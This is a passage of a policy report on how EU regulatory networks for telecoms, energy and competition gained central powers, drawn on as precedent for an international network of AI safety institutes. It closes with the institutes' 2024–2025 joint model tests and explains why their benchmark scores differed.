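In May 2009, while the argument over the Authority continued, the Commission recommended a single method for calculating termination fees. Regulators were to count only the costs that an operator would avoid if it stopped delivering other networks' calls, as in the 1-cent calculation above. The Commission wanted the method in place by the end of 2012 and expected mobile fees to fall to between 1.5 and 3 cents a minute.

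Most regulators adopted the recommendation, some of them late, and by the middle of the 2010s mobile fees in most countries were around 1 cent. Fees had already been falling before 2009, so the recommendation doesn't fully explain the lower level. It probably did more to narrow the differences between countries, because it removed the main disagreement over method.

Germany's regulator kept a different method for setting mobile fees. In 2013 the Commission used the new procedure to recommend that the regulator amend or withdraw its fees of about 1.8 cents, which were well above those in countries that had followed the recommended method. The regulator gave its reasons and kept the fees. The Commission could not block them because they were a remedy.

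Legislators ended such disputes in 2018 by telling the Commission to consult BEREC and set one maximum fee for the whole EU. The Commission's binding regulation took effect in July 2021 and lowered the mobile maximum in steps, reaching 0.2 cents a minute in 2024. For a million minutes, the Cypriot operator in the earlier example would now pay at most €2,000 instead of €180,000.

Legislators took a similar shortcut with retail prices. In 2018 a standard call to another EU country cost on average about three times as much as a domestic one, and up to eight times in some countries. The 2018 regulation capped the price for consumers at 19 cents a minute from May 2019.

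The termination fees show how far soft law can spread a method, and how long that takes. Nineteen years passed between the creation of the ERG and the common maximum. That maximum has no equivalent in AI testing. Once legislators set a price, regulators no longer need to calculate it separately, but AI institutes will have to keep measuring because legislators cannot set a model's score on a test of hacking ability. The 2009 recommendation, with its shared method and its German exception, is therefore a more useful precedent for the institutes than the 2021 cap.

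### The Digital Networks Act

On 21 January 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act, a regulation that would replace most of the EU's existing telecoms law. According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), the Commission chose a regulation instead of directives so that the rules would apply uniformly. Parliament's *Digital Networks Act*, an official summary of the proposal, says the Act would also repeal the current BEREC regulation. The summary describes EU telecoms as still split into 27 national markets, much as the Commission did in 2007.

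BEREC would remain, but its support office would become an Office for Digital Networks with its own tasks. The new Office would prepare an EU plan for crises that affect digital networks and report on progress towards a single market. Its staff could chair BEREC's working groups, which experts from national regulators chair now. The Office would also support a new Radio Spectrum Policy Body, which would replace the group of national officials who advise on radio frequencies.

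The Commission would gain the power to veto the Office's staffing and financial decisions and, more importantly, to block several kinds of national regulators' remedies. In its early assessment, published in March, BEREC (2026) called the veto over remedies unjustified because these had until now been the national regulators' responsibility. It also complained that the proposal left the Commission's criteria unclear. The Commission could also issue binding rules on subjects that BEREC's guidelines already covered, without having to ask for BEREC's opinion.

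In a June paper on governance, BEREC (2026) warned of a gradual transition to a centralised agency. It accepted a stronger support office but wanted to be responsible for the crisis plan and the single market report itself. It also opposed letting national bodies without the guarantees of independence that regulators have join its working groups.

Another objection concerns voting. The proposal would let BEREC's board take decisions by a simple majority, as it already does for many of them. Opinions on national drafts and several types of guidelines would need 14 votes instead of 18. BEREC says the two-thirds rule encourages discussion and has never prevented it from adopting ambitious texts. That is only moderately reassuring, since members may not propose a text they expect to fall short of 18 votes. BEREC also has an interest in defending its autonomy, but it cites a 2026 study by the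 consultancy PwC for the Commission, which found the present arrangement largely effective and efficient.

The existing radio spectrum group also opposes the plan. According to Telecompaper's *EU radio spectrum advisor questions proposed licensing reforms*, it does not want the new agency to combine much of its work with BEREC's.

Parliament and the Council both have to approve the act. On 22 October 2026 Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen urged them to preserve the core of the proposal (Maci, 2026, *Virkkunen*). A week later *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* (Stecher, 2026), a post on a technology industry group's blog, criticised a recent report by Michał Kobosko, who leads Parliament's work on the act, for extending old telecoms obligations to new kinds of company. Stecher's complaint was about costs to business rather than BEREC's powers. Until the two institutions agree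 on a text, the 2018 regulation stays in force and BEREC remains a network.

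## Energy: an agency that decides when national regulators cannot agree

In July 2009, the European Parliament and the governments created an EU agency for energy, four months before they settled for BEREC in telecoms. The Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) leaves most decisions to national regulators, but it decides certain cross-border questions if they cannot agree.

Energy regulators mainly oversee the companies that own electricity grids and gas pipelines. Most of these companies are monopolies, so the regulator controls what they charge and the terms on which they carry other companies' power or gas. In 2000 national regulators founded a voluntary association, the Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER). In 2003 the European Commission added an official advisory body, the European Regulators' Group for Electricity and Gas (ERGEG). ERGEG wrote voluntary guidelines,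 including one on access to gas storage sites (CEER, *The ERGEG Work on Storage and LNG*, 2007). Neither body could make decisions that were binding on regulators or companies.

### A power line with two regulators

A power line between two countries falls under two national regulators, each responsible only for its own side. Suppose a new line would cost €400 million, split equally between the countries. The importing country would gain €500 million, because its power would become cheaper, and the exporting country would gain €100 million. The line is worth building, since the total benefit of €600 million exceeds the cost. But customers in the exporting country would pay €200 million for a benefit of €100 million, so their regulator has good reason to refuse. The other regulator cannot overrule it, and may have no legal power to make its own customers pay for construction abroad. Both regulators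 would be doing their jobs properly, but nobody would have the power to decide about the line as a whole.

Better guidelines could not solve this, because guidelines only advise regulators on how to use the powers they already have. ERGEG (2006) argued that national regulators' powers had to be "compatible and complementary" for a European market to develop, and set out to identify the gaps in those powers, both at home and across borders. ERGEG followed this with recommendations on the framework for providing cross-border lines in its *Cross Border Framework for Electricity Transmission Network Infrastructure* (2007).

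The European Commission came to a similar view after investigating competition in the sector, and published the full inquiry as *DG Competition Report on Energy Sector Inquiry* (2007). In the accompanying summary, it named four priorities, including removing regulatory gaps, "in particular for cross border issues". When it proposed the agency later that year, it complained, much as it had in telecoms, that waiting for 27 regulators, and in energy also more than 30 grid operators, to agree had produced no real decisions on the difficult issues.

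Energy regulators were more receptive to stronger central oversight than telecoms regulators were. The Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER) strongly endorsed the call for new legislation and supported stronger independent oversight at national and EU level, according to the Commission's account on the legislation tracker EU Monitor. Parliament also wanted regulators to cooperate through an EU body, but it insisted that they remain solely responsible for decisions affecting their own national markets, according to Parltrack's summary of its report.

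As a result, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 713/2009* (2009) gave ACER a narrow power. It could decide on matters such as access to cross-border infrastructure only if the national regulators had failed to agree within six months or had jointly asked it to decide. ACER opened in Ljubljana in 2011 and took over ERGEG's role, while CEER continued as a voluntary association.

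### How ACER takes over a decision

In 2016 the Commission proposed to strengthen ACER because national regulators still took all the main decisions, even where a region needed a common solution. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/942* (2019), which replaced the 2009 regulation, now covers a wide range of technical methods. EU law often sets an aim, such as making as much cross-border grid capacity available as is safe, and leaves grid operators to propose the method. If a method needs the approval of every regulator in the EU, the operators generally send it straight to ACER. A method for one region usually goes through these steps:

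1. The region's grid operators send a joint proposal to its regulators.
2. The regulators have six months to agree unanimously, and can jointly request up to six more.
3. If they fail, or if they jointly ask ACER to decide, the case passes to ACER, which has six months.
4. ACER consults the regulators and operators and can rewrite the proposal.
5. ACER's Director submits a draft decision to the Board of Regulators, on which each country's regulator has one vote. The Director can adopt the decision only if two thirds of the members present support it.
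6. A regulator or company that the decision directly concerns has two months to appeal to ACER's Board of Appeal. If it loses, it can go to the EU's General Court.

The Commission attends the Board of Regulators but has no vote. The board can propose amendments, and a Director who disagrees with them can withdraw the draft, giving written reasons. So the agency cannot adopt a method that most national regulators oppose, but one regulator can no longer prevent a decision. If all 27 members attend, 18 votes are enough, so a regulator that single-handedly blocked a regional agreement would need nine allies to block ACER's decision.

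The Board of Appeal has six members, who must be independent of the rest of ACER, and at least four have to support a ruling. They can confirm a decision or send it back, and ACER has to follow their ruling. An appeal does not normally suspend the decision, which matters because the litigation can last much longer than the original dispute.

ACER has less power over decisions that belong to a single regulator. Another regulator can ask it for an opinion on whether such a decision complies with EU energy rules. If the regulator that made the decision does not follow the opinion within four months, ACER can only inform the Commission and the government concerned.

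### How much power can cross a border?

The longest-running dispute over one of ACER's decisions concerns capacity calculation, which determines how much electricity companies may trade across borders. The largest capacity calculation region, Core, covers 13 countries from France to Romania (ACER, 2026). Its grid operators need a common method because electricity spreads over every available path, regardless of the route in a contract. A sale from France to Germany therefore also loads lines in Belgium and deep inside Germany.

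Suppose that 8% of any extra trade between two countries flows over a line inside one of them, and that this line can safely carry another 40 megawatts. If the operators count the line when they calculate how much trade to allow, they can allow only 40 ÷ 0.08 = 500 megawatts more. If they leave it out, they can allow more than that, but the local operator may then have to prevent an overload by paying one power station to produce less and another to produce more. Which lines the operators count therefore affects how much trade they allow and who pays for congestion.

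This is more like an AI evaluation than most of what securities and telecoms regulators do. The operators try to measure what a system can do, and their answer depends on choices of method that look minor.

The operators submitted two proposals in September 2017, one for day-ahead trade and one for same-day trade. The regulators asked for changes, received new versions in June 2018 and had two months to decide on them, but could not agree unanimously. In September they told ACER that they had approved 19 of 29 points, but that the proposals lacked clear definitions and were "far from being enforceable", so the failure was partly the operators' fault. ACER adopted its own version of both methods on 21 February 2019, 17 months after the first proposals and six months after the regulators' final letter.

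Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, objected to the conditions that ACER had attached to counting internal lines. The operators had to show that counting each line was the most economically efficient way to manage its congestion. They had to consider alternatives such as expanding the grid or redrawing the zones within which electricity has a single wholesale price. They also had to assess what would happen if they left out every line that carried less than 10% of the extra trade, which would have excluded the line in the example above.

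### Seven years of appeals

ACER's Board of Appeal rejected the Bundesnetzagentur's challenge in July 2019, and the regulator went to court. It argued that ACER should have decided only the ten open points and respected the regulators' agreement on the other 19. It also invoked subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where national action is not enough.

The General Court (2022) rejected both arguments. ACER takes over the whole question when regulators fail to agree, because settling a disputed part of a method may require changing an agreed one. The subsidiarity argument failed because ACER had acted only after national regulators could not agree, and they kept a central role through their votes on its board.

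The court nevertheless annulled the Board of Appeal's ruling for a different reason. The board had not checked ACER's methods against a new electricity law that had come into force on 4 July 2019, a week before the ruling. The board made that check in 2023 and upheld the methods again. The Bundesnetzagentur and the German government sued.

This time they won on the substance, for reasons given in the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Court annuls a decision of ACER* (2025). Legislators had already said that internal lines could count only if cross-border trade significantly affected them, and ACER had no right to add an economic test. It also did not matter whether ACER's alternatives were more efficient than the legislators' solution. Like ESMA, ACER can exercise discretion only within the limits that legislators set.

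ACER's *Decision No 07/2026* (2026) deleted the unlawful conditions in June 2026, almost nine years after the operators' first proposal. None of the parties commented on the draft. A month later ACER had to remove several more paragraphs that no longer made sense without those conditions, after operators warned that leaving them in might affect the safe running of the grid.

The operators began using the day-ahead method on 8 June 2022, before the nine years were up and while the first court case was still pending. The court eventually struck out a few conditions but did not replace the method. The fallback gave 13 countries a common procedure that their regulators had been unable to agree on. It also allowed a national regulator to show, though very slowly, that the central body had exceeded its powers.

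In September 2024 the General Court also ruled on six challenges to ACER's method for sharing the costs of relieving congestion in the same region. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Electricity transmission* (2024) lists the French and German regulators and several grid operators among the challengers. The court annulled the parts of the Board of Appeal's decision where ACER had departed from the applicable law. ACER (2026) amended the cost-sharing rules in July 2026.

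### One regulator against twelve

The procedure also applied in a more recent case, in which a single regulator objected. In November 2025 the Core operators proposed ten changes to the day-ahead method. ACER's *Decision No 10/2026* (2026) records that all the regulators supported nine of them and only Slovakia's opposed the tenth.

That change concerned rights to cross-border capacity, which traders can buy months in advance. The existing method guaranteed that the next day's capacity would cover the rights already sold. The operators wanted to remove this guarantee so that the state of the grid, rather than past sales, would determine how much trade was safe. The Slovak regulator was concerned that if congestion income turned negative, the operators would share the loss. It considered this unacceptable while the region still lacked a truly coordinated way of calculating long-term capacity.

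On 30 March 2026 the regulators referred the whole proposal to ACER, including the nine changes that nobody disputed. ACER considered the Slovak objection but found no significant harm to the operators' finances in its simulations. It also accepted suggestions from the French and Luxembourg regulators on other points. The Board of Regulators approved the decision on 8 July, and ACER adopted it on 16 July, three and a half months after the referral.

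One of the undisputed changes concerned how operators predict the load that trade will put on the grid. They have to assume which power stations will produce more when a country exports more, and they had been making that assumption in different ways. After two studies, they proposed a common approach, but an operator may use another if it performs better. AI institutes could similarly share a default elicitation method and require any institute that departs from it to show that its own method gives a more accurate result.

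It is unclear whether the fallback makes regulators more or less willing to compromise. A regulator has a reason to settle early if it expects ACER to rule against it, but can wait if it expects to win. The Core regulators still approved several amendments to the day-ahead method themselves after 2019. But according to ACER (2026), they failed to agree on a related change to the long-term method and referred it to ACER in February 2026.

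### From monitoring trades to investigating them

ACER's other main task is to watch for market abuse. In 2011 the EU banned insider trading and market manipulation in wholesale energy through a regulation called REMIT. ACER collects trading data from across the EU and looks for suspicious patterns, but national regulators originally did all the investigating. At the end of September 2024, 371 cases were open, according to Agence Europe's *ACER records 371 cases of infringement of REMIT regulation under investigation* (2024). Authorities had opened 31 cases and closed 24 in the previous three months.

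ACER's monitoring gave it the widest view of the market, but only national regulators could act on what it found. A trader might be based in one country, place misleading orders in a second and profit from the price in a third. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) noted that it could be difficult to decide which regulator should investigate such a case, and that joint action required complicated arrangements. It gave ACER the power to investigate cross-border cases itself, partly because of the experience ACER had gained from monitoring.

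ACER can now investigate suspected abuse that affects two or more countries. It can request information, carry out on-site inspections and take statements, according to its *REMIT investigations*. If a company refuses an inspection or withholds information, ACER can impose periodic penalty payments of 3% of the company's average daily turnover, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. For a company with annual sales of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, that would be €300,000 a day.

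National regulators kept two safeguards. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Wholesale energy markets* reports that they have up to three months to object to an ACER investigation if they have formally opened or already conducted their own into the same facts. They also remain responsible for enforcement, including fines for the abuse itself. But ACER's Director needs the Board of Regulators' approval only for decisions on common methods, not for decisions in these investigations.

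This division of labour could make evidence more consistent than verdicts, because regulators in several countries may receive the same findings from ACER and still impose different fines. The 2024 regulation leaves less room for such differences by providing a common list of fines, maximum amounts and criteria for setting them. It is too early to judge the results, since ACER published its detailed rules for investigations only on 2 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ACER unveils how it will conduct cross-border investigations* (2026).

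### Limits on ACER's future powers

For some types of rule that the Commission has adopted since July 2019, ACER no longer decides automatically when regulators fail to agree. At least 60% of the regulators concerned have to ask it to decide, which means eight in a region of 13. Twelve regulators could still get a decision over a single objection, but if only seven wanted ACER to decide, the disagreement would remain unresolved.

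The 2019 regulation requires the Commission to report every three years on whether ACER should have a larger role in such disputes, with the second report due by 31 October 2026. It also set a deadline of 31 October 2025 for a wider review of ACER's decision-making powers. In both cases the Commission can propose legislation, which Parliament and the governments would have to approve. Opponents would probably argue, as the Bundesnetzagentur has in its lawsuits, that ACER should respect whatever national regulators have managed to agree and should not add its own policy aims. The General Court has rejected the first argument under the present law but largely accepted the second.

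## Why the European networks gained central powers

By 2011, securities, telecoms and energy each had a stronger central body than before, but only the new securities and energy bodies could overrule a national regulator.

| | Securities (ESMA) | Telecoms (BEREC) | Energy (ACER) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggered reform | The financial crisis of 2008 | A Commission review that found uneven regulation | A Commission inquiry that found gaps at borders |
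| What the old network could not do | Take binding decisions, or act fast | Bind its members, or act against a few dissenters | Decide a cross-border dispute |
| What the new body can decide alone | Registration and fines for rating agencies, disputes between regulators, some emergency measures | Only its own opinions and guidelines | Cross-border methods when regulators cannot agree, and whether to investigate cross-border market abuse |
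| Who votes | Heads of national regulators | National regulators | National regulators, on the Director's drafts of common methods |

Researchers disagree about what drove these reforms. Some point to the limits of guidelines, some to crises and cross-border effects, and others to the ambitions of the institutions involved or the influence of existing bodies.

### Guidelines and conflicting interests

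One claim is that soft law works while regulators want roughly the same thing and fails once their interests diverge. Opinio Juris' *Response to D. Zaring* (2009), part of an exchange between legal scholars, argues that international networks of regulators suit coordination problems but not distributive or enforcement problems. In a coordination problem, everyone gains from having a common rule and cares little which one. In a distributive problem, any common rule leaves somebody worse off. In an enforcement problem, a member can gain by breaking a rule that the others keep.

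The European cases broadly fit this pattern. Regulators lost little by adopting CESR's first accounting standard, and most had largely done so within seven years. By contrast, a common method for setting termination fees would have cost Bulgarian operators much of the 18 cents a minute they received. No guideline could make an energy regulator charge its own customers for a power line that mainly helped neighbouring countries.

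In 2005, 25 telecoms regulators received a questionnaire asking whether they felt obliged to follow the opinions of the European Regulators Group (ERG), BEREC's predecessor. Only six replied, and all said no. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, but one senior official plausibly explained that ignoring an opinion brought "no sanction, social or otherwise".

The networks were held back by a lack of powers and resources as well as by their reliance on soft law. *Network governance and multi-level delegation* (Coen and Thatcher, 2008) found that governments and the Commission had given them very broad tasks but few powers and hardly any resources. CESR's secretariat started with seven staff and a secretary general, and the ERG's apparently consisted of three people, all supplied by the Commission. Lamfalussy himself complained that CESR had too few staff to make the new system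 work. ESMA later grew to more than 270 staff. Some of the apparent failure of soft law may have been due to having too few people to write it and check whether anyone followed it.

Conflicting interests make a central decision more useful, but they also give governments a reason to refuse one. Tarrant and Kelemen (2007) argue in *Building the Eurocracy* that the more governments disagree over who gains and loses from regulation, the less likely they are to give power to an independent European body. A government that expects to lose from common decisions would rather decide for itself. Even Britain, which had opened its telecoms market early, opposed a European regulator in the mid-1990s because it feared that less market-minded governments would control it.

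This helps explain why telecoms did not get an agency with the power to decide, but it fits energy less well. Disputes over who pays for a power line are highly distributive, yet legislators gave ACER the final decision on some of them. They may have accepted this more readily because ACER could decide only after national regulators had failed to agree, and those regulators could still vote down its draft.

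### Crises and borders

The financial crisis clearly helped the securities network gain central powers. For *How to tame the beast*, Maggetti and Vagionaki (2022) interviewed nine people who had worked in or with the securities and competition networks. Several said that ESMA would not have been established in 2011 without the crisis. They were recalling events from about a decade earlier, but the record supports them, since governments had settled for a committee before the crisis and backed an agency within months of its worst phase.

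The EU created no comparable agency for telecoms, which had faced no comparable emergency. Energy is harder to classify because it did have an emergency, though not one on the scale of the financial crisis. On 4 November 2006 a German grid operator switched off a power line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass, and the resulting overloads cut power to about 15 million European households, some as far away as Spain. The blackout showed that a decision in one country could cause the grid to fail in another. Governments were also increasingly worried about energy security, which Coen and Thatcher note was part of the background when the Commission raised the idea of a European energy regulator.

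Comparing powers within each sector is a better test of whether cross-border effects led to centralisation than comparing sectors, because legislators centralised some powers and kept others national. ACER can settle a regional dispute over grid capacity but can only give an opinion on a decision that belongs to a single regulator. In telecoms, the EU now caps termination fees and the price of calls to other EU countries, both of which affect what people in one country pay to reach another, but most decisions on access to local broadband lines are still national. ESMA's first direct powers were over rating agencies, whose ratings investors used in every country.

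The pattern is fairly strong, but it has exceptions. Central counterparties and large exchanges also serve customers across Europe, yet national regulators still supervise most of them. Germany's effort to keep ESMA from supervising Deutsche Börse suggests that cross-border effects lead governments to consider centralizing a power, but a government with an important company at home can still block the transfer.

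### Who wanted the power

A less flattering explanation is that each institution tried to increase, or at least keep, its own power. According to Tarrant and Kelemen, the Commission has usually preferred to regulate by itself. Its second choice is an EU agency with considerable independence from national regulators, and it has promoted networks only when it could not get support for anything more central. In telecoms it even offered to give up its own powers if the ERG would decide on companies' obligations by majority vote, but the ERG refused.

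Maggetti and Vagionaki apply a similar argument to securities. CESR had set up more and more expert groups, started taking some decisions by qualified majority and spread standards that regulators widely adopted. EU institutions and some governments came to see it as a political player that answered only to its members. Turning it into an agency, ESMA, gave it more power but also brought it under control. Its budget goes through the Commission, and it has to account for its work to Parliament. One interviewee thought it now worked more for the EU institutions than for the national authorities.

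National regulators had ambitions as well, and the best evidence comes from telecoms. For *Institutional Path-dependencies in Europe’s Networked Modes of Governance*, Boeger and Corkin conducted 44 interviews about the negotiations that produced BEREC, 21 of them with officials of national regulators. Early on, the regulators agreed on a two-page paper, rejecting a central agency and proposing a stronger network with a small secretariat. They opposed a Commission veto over remedies and would accept only a "pause for reflection" in which the network could give its opinion.

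An ERG project team then followed the negotiations and drafted amendments. The ERG's chair presented the group's views to Parliament as technical advice, while individual regulators lobbied ministries and members of Parliament. Ofcom, the British regulator, worked against its own government, which had supported the veto. Many of Parliament's counter-proposals closely resembled the ERG's suggestions.

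In 2009, the Czech presidency of the Council proposed a larger agency as a compromise. A few regulators apparently spent a weekend rewriting the text to suit themselves and sent it to their ministries. They said everybody accepted it. Boeger and Corkin could not confirm this story with anyone except the regulators, who had an obvious interest in telling it, but the final law was close to what the regulators had originally asked for.

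Self-interest can explain almost any outcome after the event. Telecoms regulators fought a central authority while energy regulators supported stronger European oversight, and self-interest could explain both positions. The explanation would be more useful if it predicted which powers regulators will defend. Telecoms regulators stood to lose control over remedies that they already imposed. Energy regulators had never had authority over the foreign half of a cross-border power line, so they gave up little when ACER gained the right to decide about the whole line. Securities regulators, according to Maggetti and Vagionaki, expected to gain powers through ESMA or at least keep their own. This would suggest that regulators accept a central authority more readily when it does something none of them could do alone.

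Some scholars combine self-interest and practical need in one explanation. Blauberger and Rittberger (2015), in *Conceptualizing and theorizing EU regulatory networks*, argue that practical needs explain why policymakers create a network instead of an agency, while politics explains whether the network is tight or loose. Tarrant and Kelemen (2017), in *Reconceptualizing European Union regulatory networks*, replied that politics explains the first choice too, and that their critics had misread the evidence. Since both pairs drew conflicting conclusions from the same two cases, telecoms and competition policy, another reading of those cases is unlikely to settle the matter.

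### Old bodies inside the new ones

The new bodies also built heavily on the old ones. Thatcher and Coen (2008), in *Reshaping European Regulatory Space*, traced financial services, telecoms and electricity through several rounds of reform. They found that policymakers added new bodies on top of existing ones, which they call layering, or gave existing bodies new functions, which they call conversion, but rarely abolished what was already there. Each round also created people and organisations with a stake in the next. FESCO, for instance, lobbied for a more official committee of regulators, and CESR was the result.

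ESMA was mainly a conversion of CESR, whose structures and members it kept. Telecoms has more layers because the Independent Regulators Group outlived the ERG and continued alongside BEREC with almost the same members. It continued partly because its meetings allowed regulators to agree on a position without the Commission present.

*Regulatory networks and regulatory agencification* (Levi-Faur, 2011) describes three ways an agency can relate to a network. It can replace the network, control it, or become a "networked agency" that still works largely through national regulators. ESMA and ACER mostly belong in the last group. *The creation of European regulatory agencies and its limits* (Thatcher, 2011) finds that European regulatory agencies in general resemble networks more than stand-alone agencies, partly because national regulators defended their autonomy and existing networks hindered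 anything stronger. LSE (2022) likewise reports that current and former officials of national regulators are well represented on the agencies' management boards.

This is good evidence about the form the new bodies took, but much weaker evidence about how much power they received. All three sectors began with an informal group of regulators, and the Commission then set up an official advisory group in each. If the earlier bodies had determined their successors' powers, BEREC and ACER should have ended up with similar ones.

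### Is "drift" the right word?

ESMA, BEREC and ACER all got their powers from legislation that Parliament and the governments had argued over, sometimes for years. In telecoms, legislators twice turned down a central agency. "Drift" therefore describes these changes poorly, because in everyday language it suggests a slow movement that nobody quite decided on. Thatcher and Coen's technical sense of the term, the deliberate neglect of an institution, fits even less well.

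However, the 60% threshold for referring some newer energy disputes to ACER returned some control to national regulators.

What does look like drift is the way CESR expanded between reforms, mostly without a new legal mandate.

The Commission also sometimes repeats proposals that governments have not accepted. Governments agreed to a full-time executive board for ESMA nine years after the Commission first proposed one, and the Commission has proposed a stronger telecoms centre several times since the 1990s. Because the Commission can try again at the next review, a government that opposes centralisation has to win every time. "Repeated bargaining" describes this process more accurately than "drift".

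### The competition network

The European Competition Network (ECN) has coordinated the enforcement of EU competition law since 2004 without becoming an agency. Its members are the Commission and the national authorities that act against cartels and abuses by dominant companies. Maggetti and Vagionaki compared it with CESR because the two networks started at about the same time, dealt with similarly large companies and had a comparable level of formal organisation.

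The ECN came out of a reform that moved work away from the centre. Until 2004 companies notified many of their agreements to the Commission, which alone could exempt them from the EU ban on restrictive agreements. The Commission could not handle every case and wanted to concentrate on the most serious ones, so the EU let national authorities apply the rules in full. It also kept several controls over them:

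- National authorities must apply EU competition law, alongside or instead of their own, to conduct that may affect trade between EU countries.
- They have to inform the Commission when they begin an investigation, and again at least 30 days before they order a company to stop an infringement.
- They cannot take a decision that contradicts one the Commission has already taken on the same conduct.
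- The Commission can open its own proceedings, which removes the case from the national authorities. If one of them is already working on it, the Commission has to consult that authority first.

The ECN had a strong centre from the start. Maggetti and Vagionaki conclude that EU institutions left it alone because it had stayed under control. They add that if the ECN had become as independent as CESR, the institutions would probably have tried to turn it into an agency. That is plausible but impossible to check. A simpler explanation is that the Commission had already rejected the idea of an independent competition agency in the 1990s, which would have rivalled its own competition department.

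Some of the ECN's soft law worked well. In 2006 its members endorsed a model leniency programme, a set of common terms on which a company that confesses to a cartel can escape a fine or pay less. National programmes became more alike as a result. But authorities still had unequal powers to investigate and fine companies, so the EU adopted a directive in 2018. Among other things, it requires every country to set a maximum fine of at least 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. CESR had run into the same problem with fines for insider dealing, and in both cases only legislation could solve it.

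ECN members do not always reach consistent decisions, even with binding law and a powerful centre. In April 2015 the French, Italian and Swedish authorities, which had coordinated their investigations with the Commission's help, let the hotel website Booking.com keep a clause that stopped hotels from advertising lower prices on their own websites. In December the German authority prohibited the same clause, and the Commission did not take over the case. All four authorities were applying the same EU rules to much the same contracts, but they disagreed about whether the clause did more to protect Booking.com's investment or to restrict competition.

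The ECN therefore shows that European networks do not inevitably become agencies. It is poor evidence that a network can do without a centre, and it resembles the AI Network less than CESR did, because the ECN has a common law and a member that can take over a case, while the AI Network has neither.

### Three cases out of many

The securities, telecoms and energy networks attract attention because they gained stronger centres, which makes them a biased sample. The features they shared before the reforms, such as disagreements over method or tiny secretariats, may have been just as common in networks that were never reformed. Levi-Faur looked at 36 fields of EU regulation and found an active network in 22 of them in 2010 (cited in Kerber and Wendel, 2016). Without the history of the other networks, it is impossible to say how often networks centralise or what distinguishes those that do.

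Tarrant and Kelemen found that in 2007 the network of rail regulators hardly discussed access to one another's tracks, and the network of postal regulators did not discuss access at all. The Commission had no specific powers over access in either sector. Where its powers had grown, as in gas and electricity, the regulators' networks had become more active. This suggests that regulators cooperate partly to keep the Commission from acting in their place. If so, the threat of central power helps networks succeed and is not only a response to their failure.

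The three cases are not independent of one another either. The Commission proposed the energy and telecoms bodies within two months of each other in the autumn of 2007, and largely the same governments then negotiated both proposals. Adding the banking and insurance committees would give five cases, but those committees became agencies on the same day as CESR and in the same reform.

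## The joint tests of 2024 and 2025: several institutes, the same models

Members of the AI Network have run three joint testing exercises since November 2024, and Korea and Singapore have added one of their own.

| Exercise | Published | Subject | Who ran the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | November 2024 | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
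| Language exercise | February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia; UK for hacking |
| Agent exercise | July 2025 | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Korea–Singapore exercise | January 2026 | Data leaks in everyday tasks | Korea, Singapore |

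### A gap that came from the code

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had released for anyone to download. They wanted to study the testing process rather than the model, so they accepted public benchmarks on which the best models already scored close to the maximum. One of these was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

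Chance can't explain the gap between the Singaporean and American scores. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of that share, meaning the typical error from testing only those questions, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the American score, this is √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319) = 0.0051, or about 0.5 percentage points. For the British score, it is 0.6 points. Both match the margins the institutes printed. Singapore gave no margin, but the same formula gives 0.8 points for its first score.

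The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that is √(0.51² + 0.83²), or about 1 point. The gap was 6.5 points, more than six times as large, and chance would produce a gap like that less than once in a billion comparisons. Even this overstates the probability, because the formula treats the two teams as if they had drawn different questions.

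The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes of the differences in their scores. One was the token limit, a cap on how much text the model may write (a token is a word or part of a word). A model that reasons step by step can reach the cap before it answers, and the question then counts as wrong. The other was output parsing, in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. The program might reject "$1,200" if the correct answer is stored as "1200". After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, 0.2 points below the American one. The UK's score remained 1.6 points below the American one, close to the limit of what chance could plausibly explain.

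The correction turned about 83 wrong answers into right ones, although the model's ability at maths had not changed. An institute working alone would have had little reason to doubt a respectable score like 89.9%. Singapore found the problem because two other teams had different scores and were willing to show how they got them.

### A gap that debugging can't remove

The teams also used SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test. Each question comes with a passage, but some questions can't be answered from it, so a model that makes up an answer loses marks. This time the teams deliberately used different prompts.

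| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed, and tuned to this benchmark | 82.7 |

The score is an average of F1 values, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. Suppose the correct answer has two words and the model replies with five, including those two. Its precision is 2/5, and its recall is 1 because it included both correct words. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57. A prompt that told the model to answer in as few words as possible could therefore raise its score without improving its reading.

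The British score shows roughly what the model does with ordinary instructions, and the American score shows what it can do after somebody has worked on the prompt, so neither is a mistake. A government should probably prefer the British set-up if it wants to know whether the public will get invented answers, and should prefer the American one if it wants to know the most a model can do, as it would with hacking. The institutes can agree on a single prompt for a given purpose, but sharing code won't settle which purpose to choose.

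The UK reported a margin of error of 0.4 points and the US 0.3, yet their scores were 9.4 points apart. The margins account for random variation but not the choice of prompt, so anyone who saw only one score would think it far more precise than it was. The teams partly addressed this by reporting a range of scores for differently optimised prompts. They also discussed pre-registration, or writing down the method before testing. That would fix the prompts for a benchmark like SQuAD2.0, but it might not have prevented the GSM8K problem, because people rarely think to specify how a program should read a dollar sign.

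Only the US institute ran the pilot's third benchmark, a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

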